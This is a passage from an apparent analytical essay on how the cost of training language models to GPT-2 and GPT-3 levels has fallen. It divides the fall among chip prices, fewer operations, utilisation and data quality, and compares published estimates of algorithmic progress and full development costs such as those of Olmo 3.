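The H100's speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second assumes sparsity. The TPU figure does not, so the comparable H100 speed is 989 trillion.

| | Gundlach's inputs | With the H100's speed without sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| H100 rated speed (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 989 |
| Speed per dollar of hourly rent | 575 | 288 |
| Factor from cheaper chip speed | 11 | 5.5 |
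| Factor from fewer operations | 3 | 3 |
| Remainder | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Total | 74 | 74 |

On a logarithmic scale, the correction cuts the chips' share of the fall from 56% to 40%.

The remainder should equal the improvement in utilisation, because utilisation is the only term in the formula besides rated speed per dollar and the number of operations. It also includes any error in the other inputs, and the largest error is probably in the amount of text OpenAI used.

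### How many tokens did OpenAI use?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on several passes through about 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10.7 billion tokens, but never reported the number of passes. Gundlach quotes the model database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, which lists conflicting accounts. One paper gives 12 passes, citing communication with GPT-2's developers, and another gives 20 or 100. Epoch AI considers 12 the most credible single value but uses 20 as the average of the possibilities. Gundlach uses 10, which agrees with Karpathy's figure of 100 billion tokens in total.

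The number of passes changes both the operation count and the remainder. The table scales Gundlach's factor of 3 in proportion to the passes. The last column uses Karpathy's assumption that OpenAI used 32 TPU devices for a week. At full rated speed, they could perform 8.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time.

| Passes | Tokens | Fewer operations | Remainder, H100 at 1,979 | Remainder, H100 at 989 | Implied TPU utilisation |
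|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 billion | 3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 12% |
| 12 | 128 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 14% |
| 20 | 213 billion | 6 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 24% |
| 100 | 1,070 billion | 30 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 118% |

A hundred passes would have needed more operations than the machines could perform, so either the number of passes or Karpathy's description of the hardware is wrong.

Gundlach rejects 20 passes because they push the remainder below 1, which would mean that Karpathy used his chips less efficiently in 2024 than OpenAI did in 2019. With Gundlach's inputs, the remainder is 1.1, or just under 1 if the starting price is $43,000. Correcting the H100's speed raises the remainder for 20 passes to a plausible 2.3, which removes this objection.

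Twenty passes may be a better estimate than ten, because it implies that OpenAI achieved 24% utilisation on GPT-2, close to the 22% it achieved on GPT-3 a year later. Ten passes imply only 12%. This is only weak evidence, since OpenAI used different chips for the two models. With 20 passes, the fall to $672 splits into factors of about 5.5 from chips, 6 from fewer operations and 2.3 from utilisation. Gundlach warns that the prices and pass counts could be off by a factor of four.

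### What happened to rental prices

The chip factor also depends on when the renter pays. The fullest public record comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, whose *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives H100 prices per GPU-hour back to 2023. The index blends prices from many providers and gives the large cloud companies extra weight.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
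|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.44 | $3.45 | $2.15–2.45 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
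| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

H100 rents fell steadily for two years. The typical price of a one-year contract then rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The composite index did not show the rise, probably because cloud companies change their posted prices only occasionally. On-demand machines were also sold out, so posted prices were a poor guide to what a new customer could rent.

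H100 prices rose even though most people in the market had expected NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply, to push them down. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise partly to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Supply also tightened. Contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some cloud operators then delayed or abandoned new data centres because the expected returns were too low. AI companies renewed their H100 contracts, some for another four years, which kept those chips off the market.

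SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange GPU rentals, so it has some interest in buyers feeling urgency, but later reports also show rising prices. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. It also found that the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. On 1 October the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

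By mid-October, H100 rental prices differed considerably between indexes. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 an hour for completed rentals at specialist GPU clouds and a median of $3.53 for advertised on-demand rates, though it doesn't name either index.

The chip factor depends a good deal on which of these prices is used. Compared with the 2019 TPU, it is 6.9 for an H100 at $2.74 an hour and 4.2 at $4.50. At Nebius's new price, nanochat's 1.65-hour run would cost $59 instead of $40, and MosaicML's 2022 recipe for GPT-3 would cost about $346,000 instead of $231,000.

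Renters also paid a growing premium for the speed of newer chips. In October Nebius charged $8.50 an hour for a B200, a Blackwell chip, which was 1.9 times its H100 price. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' index had put the B200 at only 1.3 times the H100. One company's list price isn't directly comparable with a market index, but B200 rents had also risen by 120% since January in the Andreessen Horowitz figures, far more than H100 rents.

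The shortage may have begun to ease in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes SpaceX cutting the rent it charges for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. This is weak evidence about H100 rents so far, because it covers one provider and a different chip.

### Fewer operations or better software?

Chip prices explain almost none of the fall since mid-2024, when Karpathy paid $3.50 per H100-hour. To find what does, Gundlach studied the NanoGPT speedrun, where every contestant uses the same chips. He had two AI tools, Claude and Codex, estimate the tokens and operations used in each record run, then compared the totals with the training times. Nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer operations. Everything else, including better use of the chips and lower-precision arithmetic, made training only about 1.1 times faster between 2024 and 2026.

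Many of the software changes in the contest's records, such as the new attention library, also reduce the number of operations, so the long list of them doesn't necessarily contradict this. AI tools' readings of dozens of programs could easily be wrong by 10% or 20%, so the true figure could be 1.3 rather than 1.1. An error large enough to make software the main cause is much less likely.

However, the contest started from an unusually good baseline. Karpathy had already tuned llm.c for the hardware in 2024, so most of the easy software gains came before the first record. The remainder in the GPT-2 calculation includes those earlier gains.

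As a separate check, nanochat's first record run, in January 2026, used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations and 24.3 GPU-hours, while Karpathy's $672 run used about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations and 192 GPU-hours. The table starts from $43,008 and assumes 10 passes.

| Factor | 2019 to July 2024 | July 2024 to January 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chip speed | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Fewer operations | 3.6 | 6.2 | 22 |
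| Higher utilisation | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Total | 64 | 9.2 | 590 |

The utilisation factor for the first period is 3.3 here, compared with the earlier remainder of 4.5, mainly because the starting price is lower and the token count is unrounded. With 20 passes, the operations factor for the whole period would be 44 and the utilisation factor 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, the reduction in operations accounts for about 48% of the whole fall with 10 passes and 59% with 20. It also accounts for most of the fall since mid-2024.

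Higher utilisation can lower the cost only so much further. Karpathy's runs rose from about 39% to 50% of the H100's rated speed, so even reaching 100% would only halve the cost.

Utilisation in large training runs has not improved steadily. It was 22% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 35% for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, a 1.6-fold increase. Several runs in between did better, including LLaMA 65B at 48%, though Meta's figure for that run probably leaves out downtime. Two smaller projects reported 21% in 2026.

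Companies still put a lot of effort into software because it makes larger models possible. Gundlach points out that moving data between chips limits model size. Chips spend more time waiting for data as their number grows, so engineers have to improve the software just to keep utilisation from falling. This work allows a bigger model at the same utilisation, a gain the cost formula doesn't include.

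### Why better text needs less compute

Karpathy's 2024 run kept GPT-2's architecture, so its saving in operations must have come mainly from the text and how he used it. Training on a token from a cookie notice takes the same 6 operations per parameter as training on a token from a textbook. If the model learns almost nothing from the cookie notice, deleting it before training saves all of those operations. Duplicates also waste operations, because a model learns less from each repeat of a page. DataComp-LM kept only about one in 63 of its raw tokens.

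The scaling equation gives a simple way to express the saving. Suppose that one filtered token teaches the model as much as q ordinary tokens:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(qD)^{\beta}}$$

If q is 2, a model of the same size reaches the same loss with half as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so it also halves. The example run of one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would need 10 billion, and its cost would fall from $253 to about $127. The best model size doesn't change, because better text has the same effect in the equation as a larger supply of ordinary text.

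The DataComp-LM experiments allow a rough estimate of q. Their 7-billion-parameter models scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU, depending on the filter used on the training data. With the best DataComp-LM dataset, a model of this size scored about 50% when trained on 276 billion tokens and 64% when trained on 2.6 trillion, a gain of about 4.3 points per doubling. At that rate, the nine points between the worst and best filters equal about two doublings of the training text, so q is about 4. The estimate assumes that a doubling adds as many points at 40% as at 60%, which may not be true.

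Nanochat gives a smaller and more direct figure. When Karpathy switched from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a factor of 1.37. The better text let a 24-layer model reach the target instead of a 26-layer one. The leaderboard CORE score also fell, from 0.2602 to 0.2571, so part of the speedup may come from a narrower margin over GPT-2, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Validation loss improved from 0.746 to 0.719, but the held-out text probably changed with the dataset, so the two may not be comparable.

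The factor of 1.37 is the gain over a dataset that was already heavily filtered, and it came only after three failed attempts with other datasets.

Developers can also rephrase text instead of discarding it, using a language model to turn a messy web page into clear prose or into questions and answers. This raises q by removing clutter. It also shows the new model the same fact in several wordings, which probably teaches it more than identical copies would. Kimi K2's developers used this method.

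Rephrasing moves some of the cost elsewhere, because another model has to generate the new text and the formula for the final run doesn't include that work. Publishing the rephrased dataset spreads the cost over everyone who uses it. The developer also needs a model whose licence allows other models to be trained on its output, which the Llama 3 licence generally doesn't.

### How much credit the data deserves

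Better text may not explain the whole saving in the operations needed to match GPT-2. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, compared with about 100 billion in the original run. He matched the smallest with fewer than 10 billion. If better text were the only cause, FineWeb-Edu would be three to four times as good as OpenAI's text in the first case and about ten times as good in the second.

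Gundlach argues that this comparison is unfair because OpenAI trained on the same 10.7 billion tokens about ten times, while Karpathy used fresh text throughout. GPT-2's dataset held only about 7 tokens per parameter for the largest model, a third of what the Chinchilla rule recommends, so OpenAI repeated the text to make up the difference. With a larger dataset of the same quality, OpenAI might have needed far fewer operations.

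The estimate of FineWeb-Edu's quality depends on how much GPT-2 learned from repeated tokens. If it learned as much from a repeated token as from a new one, FineWeb-Edu is about 3.6 times as good per token (107 billion ÷ 30 billion). If it learned nothing from the repeats, OpenAI got the same result from 10.7 billion tokens that Karpathy got from 30 billion, and FineWeb-Edu is just over a third as good per token. The true figure must lie between these, so 3.6 is an upper limit on the contribution of text quality.

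Choosing the wrong model size seems to have wasted much less of OpenAI's compute than repeating data did. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Even if every repeated token counted as fresh, the refitted equation of Besiroglu and colleagues implies that a model with about 2.5 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens, would have reached the same loss with only about 10% less compute. For the smallest GPT-2, the same calculation gives an almost threefold saving, which supports Gundlach's remark that OpenAI trained the small model less efficiently.

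Gundlach guesses that text quality alone accounted for a factor of 2 to 4 over the period, and that text and its use together accounted for a factor of about 10 or more at some scales. The rough value of 4 from DataComp-LM is at the top of his range for quality, but it compares the best filter with the worst, so the gain over a sensible earlier dataset would be smaller. I think 2 to 3 is more likely for quality alone, though even that is uncertain.

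The gain from better text also depends on how far training has gone. Gundlach reads the curves in the FineWeb paper as showing a large advantage early in training, then a stretch where it stays about the same, and then one where it grows. A single value of q is therefore a simplification, and a factor measured on a model the size of GPT-2 may not hold for one a hundred times larger.

Finally, the gain depends on the test. FineWeb-Edu may contain more text that helps with HellaSwag, in which case a different test of the same two models would show a smaller saving. The effect should be strongest for specialised subjects, where the right text is rare. Gundlach considers data a more plausible explanation for most of the progress on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, than for most of the progress in general language ability.

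## How fast does the cost fall each year, and does the rate hold for larger models?

Between 2019 and 2026, the cost of matching GPT-2's test score fell about 2.5-fold a year. Published estimates of the yearly fall in training costs range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, mostly because some researchers include cheaper chips, some include better training text, and some include the tuning that follows pretraining. For GPT-3, the rate is between 1.45-fold and 3.6-fold a year, depending on what counts as a match. The evidence covers only models much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

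### Turning two prices into a rate

annual rate = (old cost ÷ new cost)^(1 ÷ years)

Training GPT-2 cost about $43,008 in February 2019, and Karpathy's llm.c run cost $672 in July 2024. The price fell 64-fold in 5.4 years, an average of about 2.2-fold per year, so it halved about every 11 months.

| What the newer run matches | Old cost | New cost | Years | Total fall | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
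| GPT-2's design | $43,008 (February 2019) | $672 (July 2024) | 5.4 | 64 | 2.2 |
| GPT-2's CORE score, starting from the $672 run | $672 (July 2024) | $73 (January 2026) | 1.55 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2's CORE score, whole period | $43,008 (February 2019) | $73 (January 2026) | 6.95 | 589 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3's original recipe | $5.3 million (mid-2020) | $661,000 (January 2026) | 5.6 | 8 | 1.45 |
| GPT-3's predicted loss (MPT-30B) | $5.3 million (mid-2020) | $900,000 (June 2023) | 3 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
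| GPT-3's predicted loss (MPT-30B recipe) | $5.3 million (mid-2020) | $398,000 (January 2026) | 5.6 | 13 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3's MMLU score (DataComp-LM recipe) | $5.3 million (mid-2020) | $24,000 (January 2026) | 5.6 | 220 | 2.6 |

The 4.2-fold rate since mid-2024 looks like an acceleration, but some of the saving came from dropping the requirement to copy GPT-2's design.

Rates measured over short periods also vary widely. nanochat's record fell from 3.04 hours to 1.65 in the 44 days to 14 March 2026, a rate of about 160-fold a year. The speedrun record reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July and then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Its first eight months give a rate of 70-fold a year, while the next six show almost no progress.

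Long periods are much more forgiving. If OpenAI paid only half of the $43,008, the seven-year rate drops from 2.5 to 2.3.

The GPT-3 rows show some of the causes separately. The cost of repeating OpenAI's recipe unchanged falls 1.45-fold a year, solely because of better chips and higher utilisation. Training a smaller model on more text speeds the fall a little. Aiming only to match GPT-3's MMLU score, and using well-filtered text, speeds it the most.

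The 2026 rows for MPT-30B and DataComp-LM understate the rate because they combine recipes from 2023 and 2024 with 2026 rental prices, which leaves out any savings from later methods. The DataComp-LM recipe would have cost about $32,000 in mid-2024, at the on-demand price of $3.90 an hour. Measured to that date, the cost fell 3.6-fold a year.

The Llama models show an even faster fall, about seven-fold in compute alone in the year after Meta released Llama 2 7B. But part of that saving was already possible at release, because Meta had trained the model on far more text than was compute-optimal.

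### What the published estimates count

Karpathy, quoted by Willison, calculates that the cost of training GPT-2 fell 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. That rate reflects the combined effect of better chips, software, algorithms and data, according to nanochat's documentation.

Hans Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold a year excludes gains from better chips and training text, because it comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants can change neither. They cut the work needed to reach a fixed loss about 30-fold in under two years, or more than 6-fold a year. Gundlach spreads that gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which is fairer because the contest started from a 2019 design. Allowing roughly another factor of 10 for better text and better use of it raises his estimate to about 2.2-fold a year.

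METR notes that Parker Whitfill, another researcher who has studied the speedrun, estimates a 707-fold speed-up since 2019 on fixed hardware, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold fall in cost. Whitfill's figure includes gains from faster processing, such as 16-bit arithmetic. Both estimate an improvement of 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year when they count only operations.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, looked back further, to 2012. They gathered losses for 231 models on three standard collections of English text and fitted a version of the Chinchilla equation in which time itself improves the model:

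$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{\alpha' t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{\beta' t})^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Each year has the same effect as using a larger model and more text, and α′ and β′ set the size of that effect. Compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text, so if better methods double both the effective size and the effective text every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8 months.

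Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a halving about every 8 months, or about 2.8-fold a year. The first version of the paper gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The peer-reviewed version gives a wider interval of 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence, which is equivalent to 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

The estimate excludes gains from better chips and most gains from better training text. A model trained on textbooks may do much better on exams without predicting Wikipedia articles much better, and two of the three collections come from Wikipedia. The method also doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The team found no sign that progress was speeding up or slowing down.

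Test scores give higher rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability number C for each model. They then related it to training compute F:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures how good the methods are. To separate the two effects, the team estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe. Only LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

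That result rests on the slope through twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. The full range is 1- to 50-fold. The team distrusted the Llama 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it. The central estimate rose to 9-fold when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests, the post fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. A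 weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives 60-fold. The author forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Cheaper chips | Better text | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, 2019–2026 | 2.5 | Included | Included | CORE score of base models |
| Gundlach, speedrun | 1.6 | Excluded | Excluded | Loss |
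| Gundlach, with data | 2.2 | Excluded | Included | Loss and one common-sense test |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | Excluded | Mostly excluded | Loss |
| Ho and colleagues, 38 tests | 6 (1 to 50) | Excluded | Included | Test scores, mostly of tuned models |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | Excluded | Included | Test scores, including tuning |

When separate causes lower the cost of training, their yearly rates multiply. Chip speed per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year between Google's 2019 TPU and the H100 in early 2026, so a rate that excludes chips must be multiplied by about 1.3 to give the yearly fall in dollar cost. This adjustment has not worked lately, because H100 rental prices rose during 2026.

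### Why the catch-up figures are so high

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls 60-fold a year, a run that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP two years later. At 40% utilisation and $3 per H100-hour, its cost would fall from about $21 million to $5,900. At 16-fold a year, the later run would cost about $83,000.

Drops that steep on a test can be poor evidence about base models. Developers tune later models harder for the well-known tests, and the questions leak into training text over time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also score higher by spending more compute on every question. Counting those gains as progress in training is defensible, but the extra compute moves some of the cost from the developer to the user. And if a small model learns from the output of a larger one, its own training compute leaves out the compute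 spent on the larger one, so Ho and colleagues dropped such distilled models from their 2025 analysis.

Still, 3-fold looks too low when progress is measured by test scores. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, conceded this in an online discussion of the MIRI estimate. People disagree about how far above 3 the true figure lies, and the available data can't settle it.

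### Gains that grow with compute

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that number by training models with the old and new methods and comparing the results.

The team started with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a working model with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They swapped the activation function, position encoding, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and optimizer, and most of these changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the Transformer, the attention-based design behind GPT-2 and almost every later language model, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token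 at a time and carries a running memory.

Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over the LSTM, but the measured gain with all the changes combined was 7.9-fold. The improvements overlap, probably because several of them ease the same training difficulties, so one adds less when another is already in place. Estimates that multiply many published speed-ups may be too high for the same reason.

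The team then included other papers' estimates for improvements it hadn't tested: 2-fold for models that activate only some of their parameters per token, about 3-fold for better training text and 1.6-fold for better tokenisers. The combined gain was about 76-fold, 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a high loss, which even very small runs can reach, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, so the gap widened as the runs grew. The gap between a current Transformer and one with 2017-era components stayed about the same at every size, as did the gap between the two optimizers they compared.

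Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Correcting the ratio of model size to training data that Kaplan and colleagues recommended gives another 3.7-fold, and all the changes that don't depend on scale give 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefit grows with compute make up 88% of that total.

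| Compute for the run | Cost at $3 per H100-hour | Gain from better methods, 2012–2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2 cents | 20-fold | 1.3 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | $2 | 155-fold (Gundlach's interpolation) | 1.6 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | $27,000 | 3,360-fold | 2.1 |

The paper compares its rate of 2.1-fold a year with the 2.8-fold of Ho and colleagues, but part of the difference comes from how the rates are calculated. A 22,000-fold gain over the same 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year.

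The 352-fold figure is extrapolated across several powers of ten in compute from LSTMs with at most about 20 million parameters. Developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but not LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have kept up for longer. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes keep a majority share even if the measured difference in slopes is off by 25% either way. They ran no experiments on training text, which could also matter more at some sizes than at others.

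### What a low-budget imitator gets from this

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers have gained more from better methods than smaller ones. Over the period, better methods brought a gain of roughly 20- to 155-fold for someone with a few dollars of compute, and of thousands-fold for someone spending tens of thousands of dollars. At the low end of the 20- to 155-fold range, methods improved more slowly than chips, which the paper estimates improved about 32-fold per decade.

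But the starting cost of copying a recent model already reflects most of the 352-fold gain, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and every Llama were Transformers. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach says the same experiments predict a gain of only 2.85-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. The speedrun implies 6.8-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. He suspects that some speedrun tricks don't transfer to larger models and that his experiments missed some real improvements.

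Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about measurement in general. In a series of ever larger Transformers, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year only because the models get bigger, while the advantage over an ordinary Transformer of the same size doesn't grow. Both rates are accurate, but only the second describes how the cost of matching last year's model changes.

Correcting Kaplan's ratio of training data to model size gives an imitator a larger gain in compute efficiency, but this gain also comes only once. Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted equation puts it at about 1.7-fold at GPT-3's scale, and Ho and colleagues calculate 2- to 4-fold at the scale of the leading models of their time. Developers who have followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter already have this gain.

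Scale also affects who finds the next such change. A method whose advantage grows with compute may look mediocre in a small-scale test, so a small team could try it and drop it. Small teams can copy such methods after a large developer publishes them, so their rate of progress depends partly on what large developers choose to publish.

### Does the 2024 estimate mistake spending for skill?

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different problem with Ho and colleagues' approach. Their equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year, but some are ahead of others, and the quality of a developer's methods may influence how much text it trains on.

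If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, the fit attributes the methods' effect to the text and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if developers with better methods buy less text because they can win with less. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appears as 16.5% when the correlation between methods and text is 0.5, and as 93% when it is −0.5. He warns that the exact sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

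He suspects the estimate is too high. The exponent β, which describes the benefit of more text, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments where the method stays fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Because the rate of progress has β in its denominator, a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large.

The factor of nine divides the logarithm of the annual rate, and ln 2.8 divided by nine is 0.11. If the correction held for the whole estimate, the cost would therefore fall about 1.12-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. At that pace, methods would have improved 2.2-fold in the seven years after GPT-2. Speedrun contestants improved a 2019 design 31-fold without changing the training text, so the full correction is too large, at least for small models.

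The missing constant E, the loss that no model can avoid, also helps explain the gap between 0.37 and 0.04. Ho and colleagues left it out because they didn't have enough data to estimate it. In the earlier example of one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the penalty for too little text is only 0.36 of a total loss of 2.53. One per cent more text therefore lowers the total by about 0.05%, even though the exponent on the penalty is 0.37. An exponent that is small for this reason doesn't distort the halving times, because leaving out E shrinks the measured effect of time in the same proportion. Ho and colleagues found that including E made little difference to their halving times.

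Whitfill says the two exponents could differ for many reasons, and he calls the ninefold figure weak evidence in *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, his plain summary of the note. His general point still holds. The safest remedy is to hold the method fixed while varying compute. The Rosetta Stone team did this within each Llama family, but it left them with twelve models.

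### Five things under one name

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that people lump together different things when they talk about algorithmic progress. He separates changes to the learning method, techniques that make long passages practical to process, engineering for particular chips, better data, and new abilities such as following instructions, which efficiency figures don't measure. He says he had no experience training language models, and he revised the essay heavily after comments.

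He thinks changes to the learning method since the Transformer produced a gain of less than 10-fold from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year. Engineering gains are limited because utilisation can't pass 100%. He thinks the 8-month halving is largely an artefact of scale. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs were ten times as large at 2025 sizes as at 2018 sizes, Ho and colleagues' method would record another ten-fold gain over those seven years, even with no change to the algorithm.

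Byrnes also doubts the figure of about 4-fold a year that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in 2025. He thinks it includes some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, sees utilisation drop from 60% to 40% and works it back up to 60%, its engineers may record a 1.5-fold improvement. Anyone who also counts the new chips has counted that gain twice.

In the replies, one commenter pointed out that Amodei was guessing at the current rate and hadn't claimed 4-fold for every year since 2018, and Byrnes adjusted his wording. Another listed 15 methods that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including a version of Muon, which the commenter estimated gives about a 2-fold gain. A co-author replied that those methods fall outside the period the paper covers, which ends in 2023. A third commenter argued that Ho and colleagues' data include models of similar compute from different years,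 which should in principle let the fit separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, though the two rise together so closely that the result is noisy.

Byrnes reports that Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 paper, mostly agreed with the scale-dependence finding in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* but noted that the experiments were small.

His breakdown of the GPT-2 saving is a guess, but it holds up. He splits the 600-fold fall into factors of 6 for chips, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. Learning methods and data both reduce the number of operations, by a combined factor of 40. If OpenAI made 20 passes through its text, calculations from the run logs give a factor of 44 for fewer operations and 2.1 for better utilisation, close to his 40 and 2.5. If it made 10 passes, the factors are 22 and 4.2, which fit less well.

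### Choosing a rate

Small differences between rates compound quickly. A run that costs $1 million today would cost the following after three years:

| What stays fixed | Annual rate | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, training text and chips | 1.6 | $244,000 |
| A base model's test score, with everything else free to change | 2.5 | $64,000 |
| A tuned model's test scores, on the same chips (central estimate) | 6 | $4,600 |
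| A tuned model's test scores, on the same chips (highest estimate) | 60 | $5 |

The best-supported estimate is that the dollar cost of training a base model to a given test score falls 2.5-fold a year. It comes from GPT-2, where the whole calculation is visible, and the estimates for GPT-3's MMLU score are close, at 2.6- to 3.6-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8-fold is similar but narrower, since it leaves out improvements in chips and most of the benefit of better training text.

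A rate of 1.6 suits someone who expects no help from cheaper chips or better data, which is realistic for a year like 2026, when chip rents rose. The 6-fold estimate and MIRI's figures apply to tuned assistants. They are relevant to how long a developer can keep such a model's abilities to itself, but they would badly overstate how fast the price of pretraining falls.

There is little direct evidence for any of these rates above about 10²³ FLOP, the compute of the long DataComp-LM run and of MPT-30B. The medium speedrun track gained slightly less than the small one when Jordan scaled the methods up. The gains that grow with scale would make costs fall faster for larger models, but large developers have already taken them. Better text also saves less on a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which had little text to spare. For large models, a fall of about 2.1-fold a year is a more cautious assumption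 than 2.5-fold. It combines 1.6-fold for methods with the long-run 1.3-fold for chips, and drops to 1.6-fold while chip rents stay high.

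## What do the published cost figures leave out?

A published training cost usually covers one successful run. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs, staff, data preparation, testing and idle machines. The final runs took 18% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, a fully open model family whose developers have accounted for all their computing. Final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. A developer who follows a published recipe can skip most of the experiments, so the total cost can be much closer to that of the final run.

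### One developer's full account

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in late 2025 with its data, code and training logs. The family has base models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, plus tuned versions of each. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the H100 time for the whole project. The dollar figures below use a rate of $3 per H100-hour.

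| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs only | Development share | Full cost | Final-run cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% | $12.2 million | $3.9 million |
| Later training on selected text, and tests of text mixtures | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 97.5% | $7.4 million | $0.2 million |
| Tuning into assistants | 1.78 million | 138,000 | 92% | $5.3 million | $0.4 million |
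| Total | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 82% | $25.0 million | $4.5 million |

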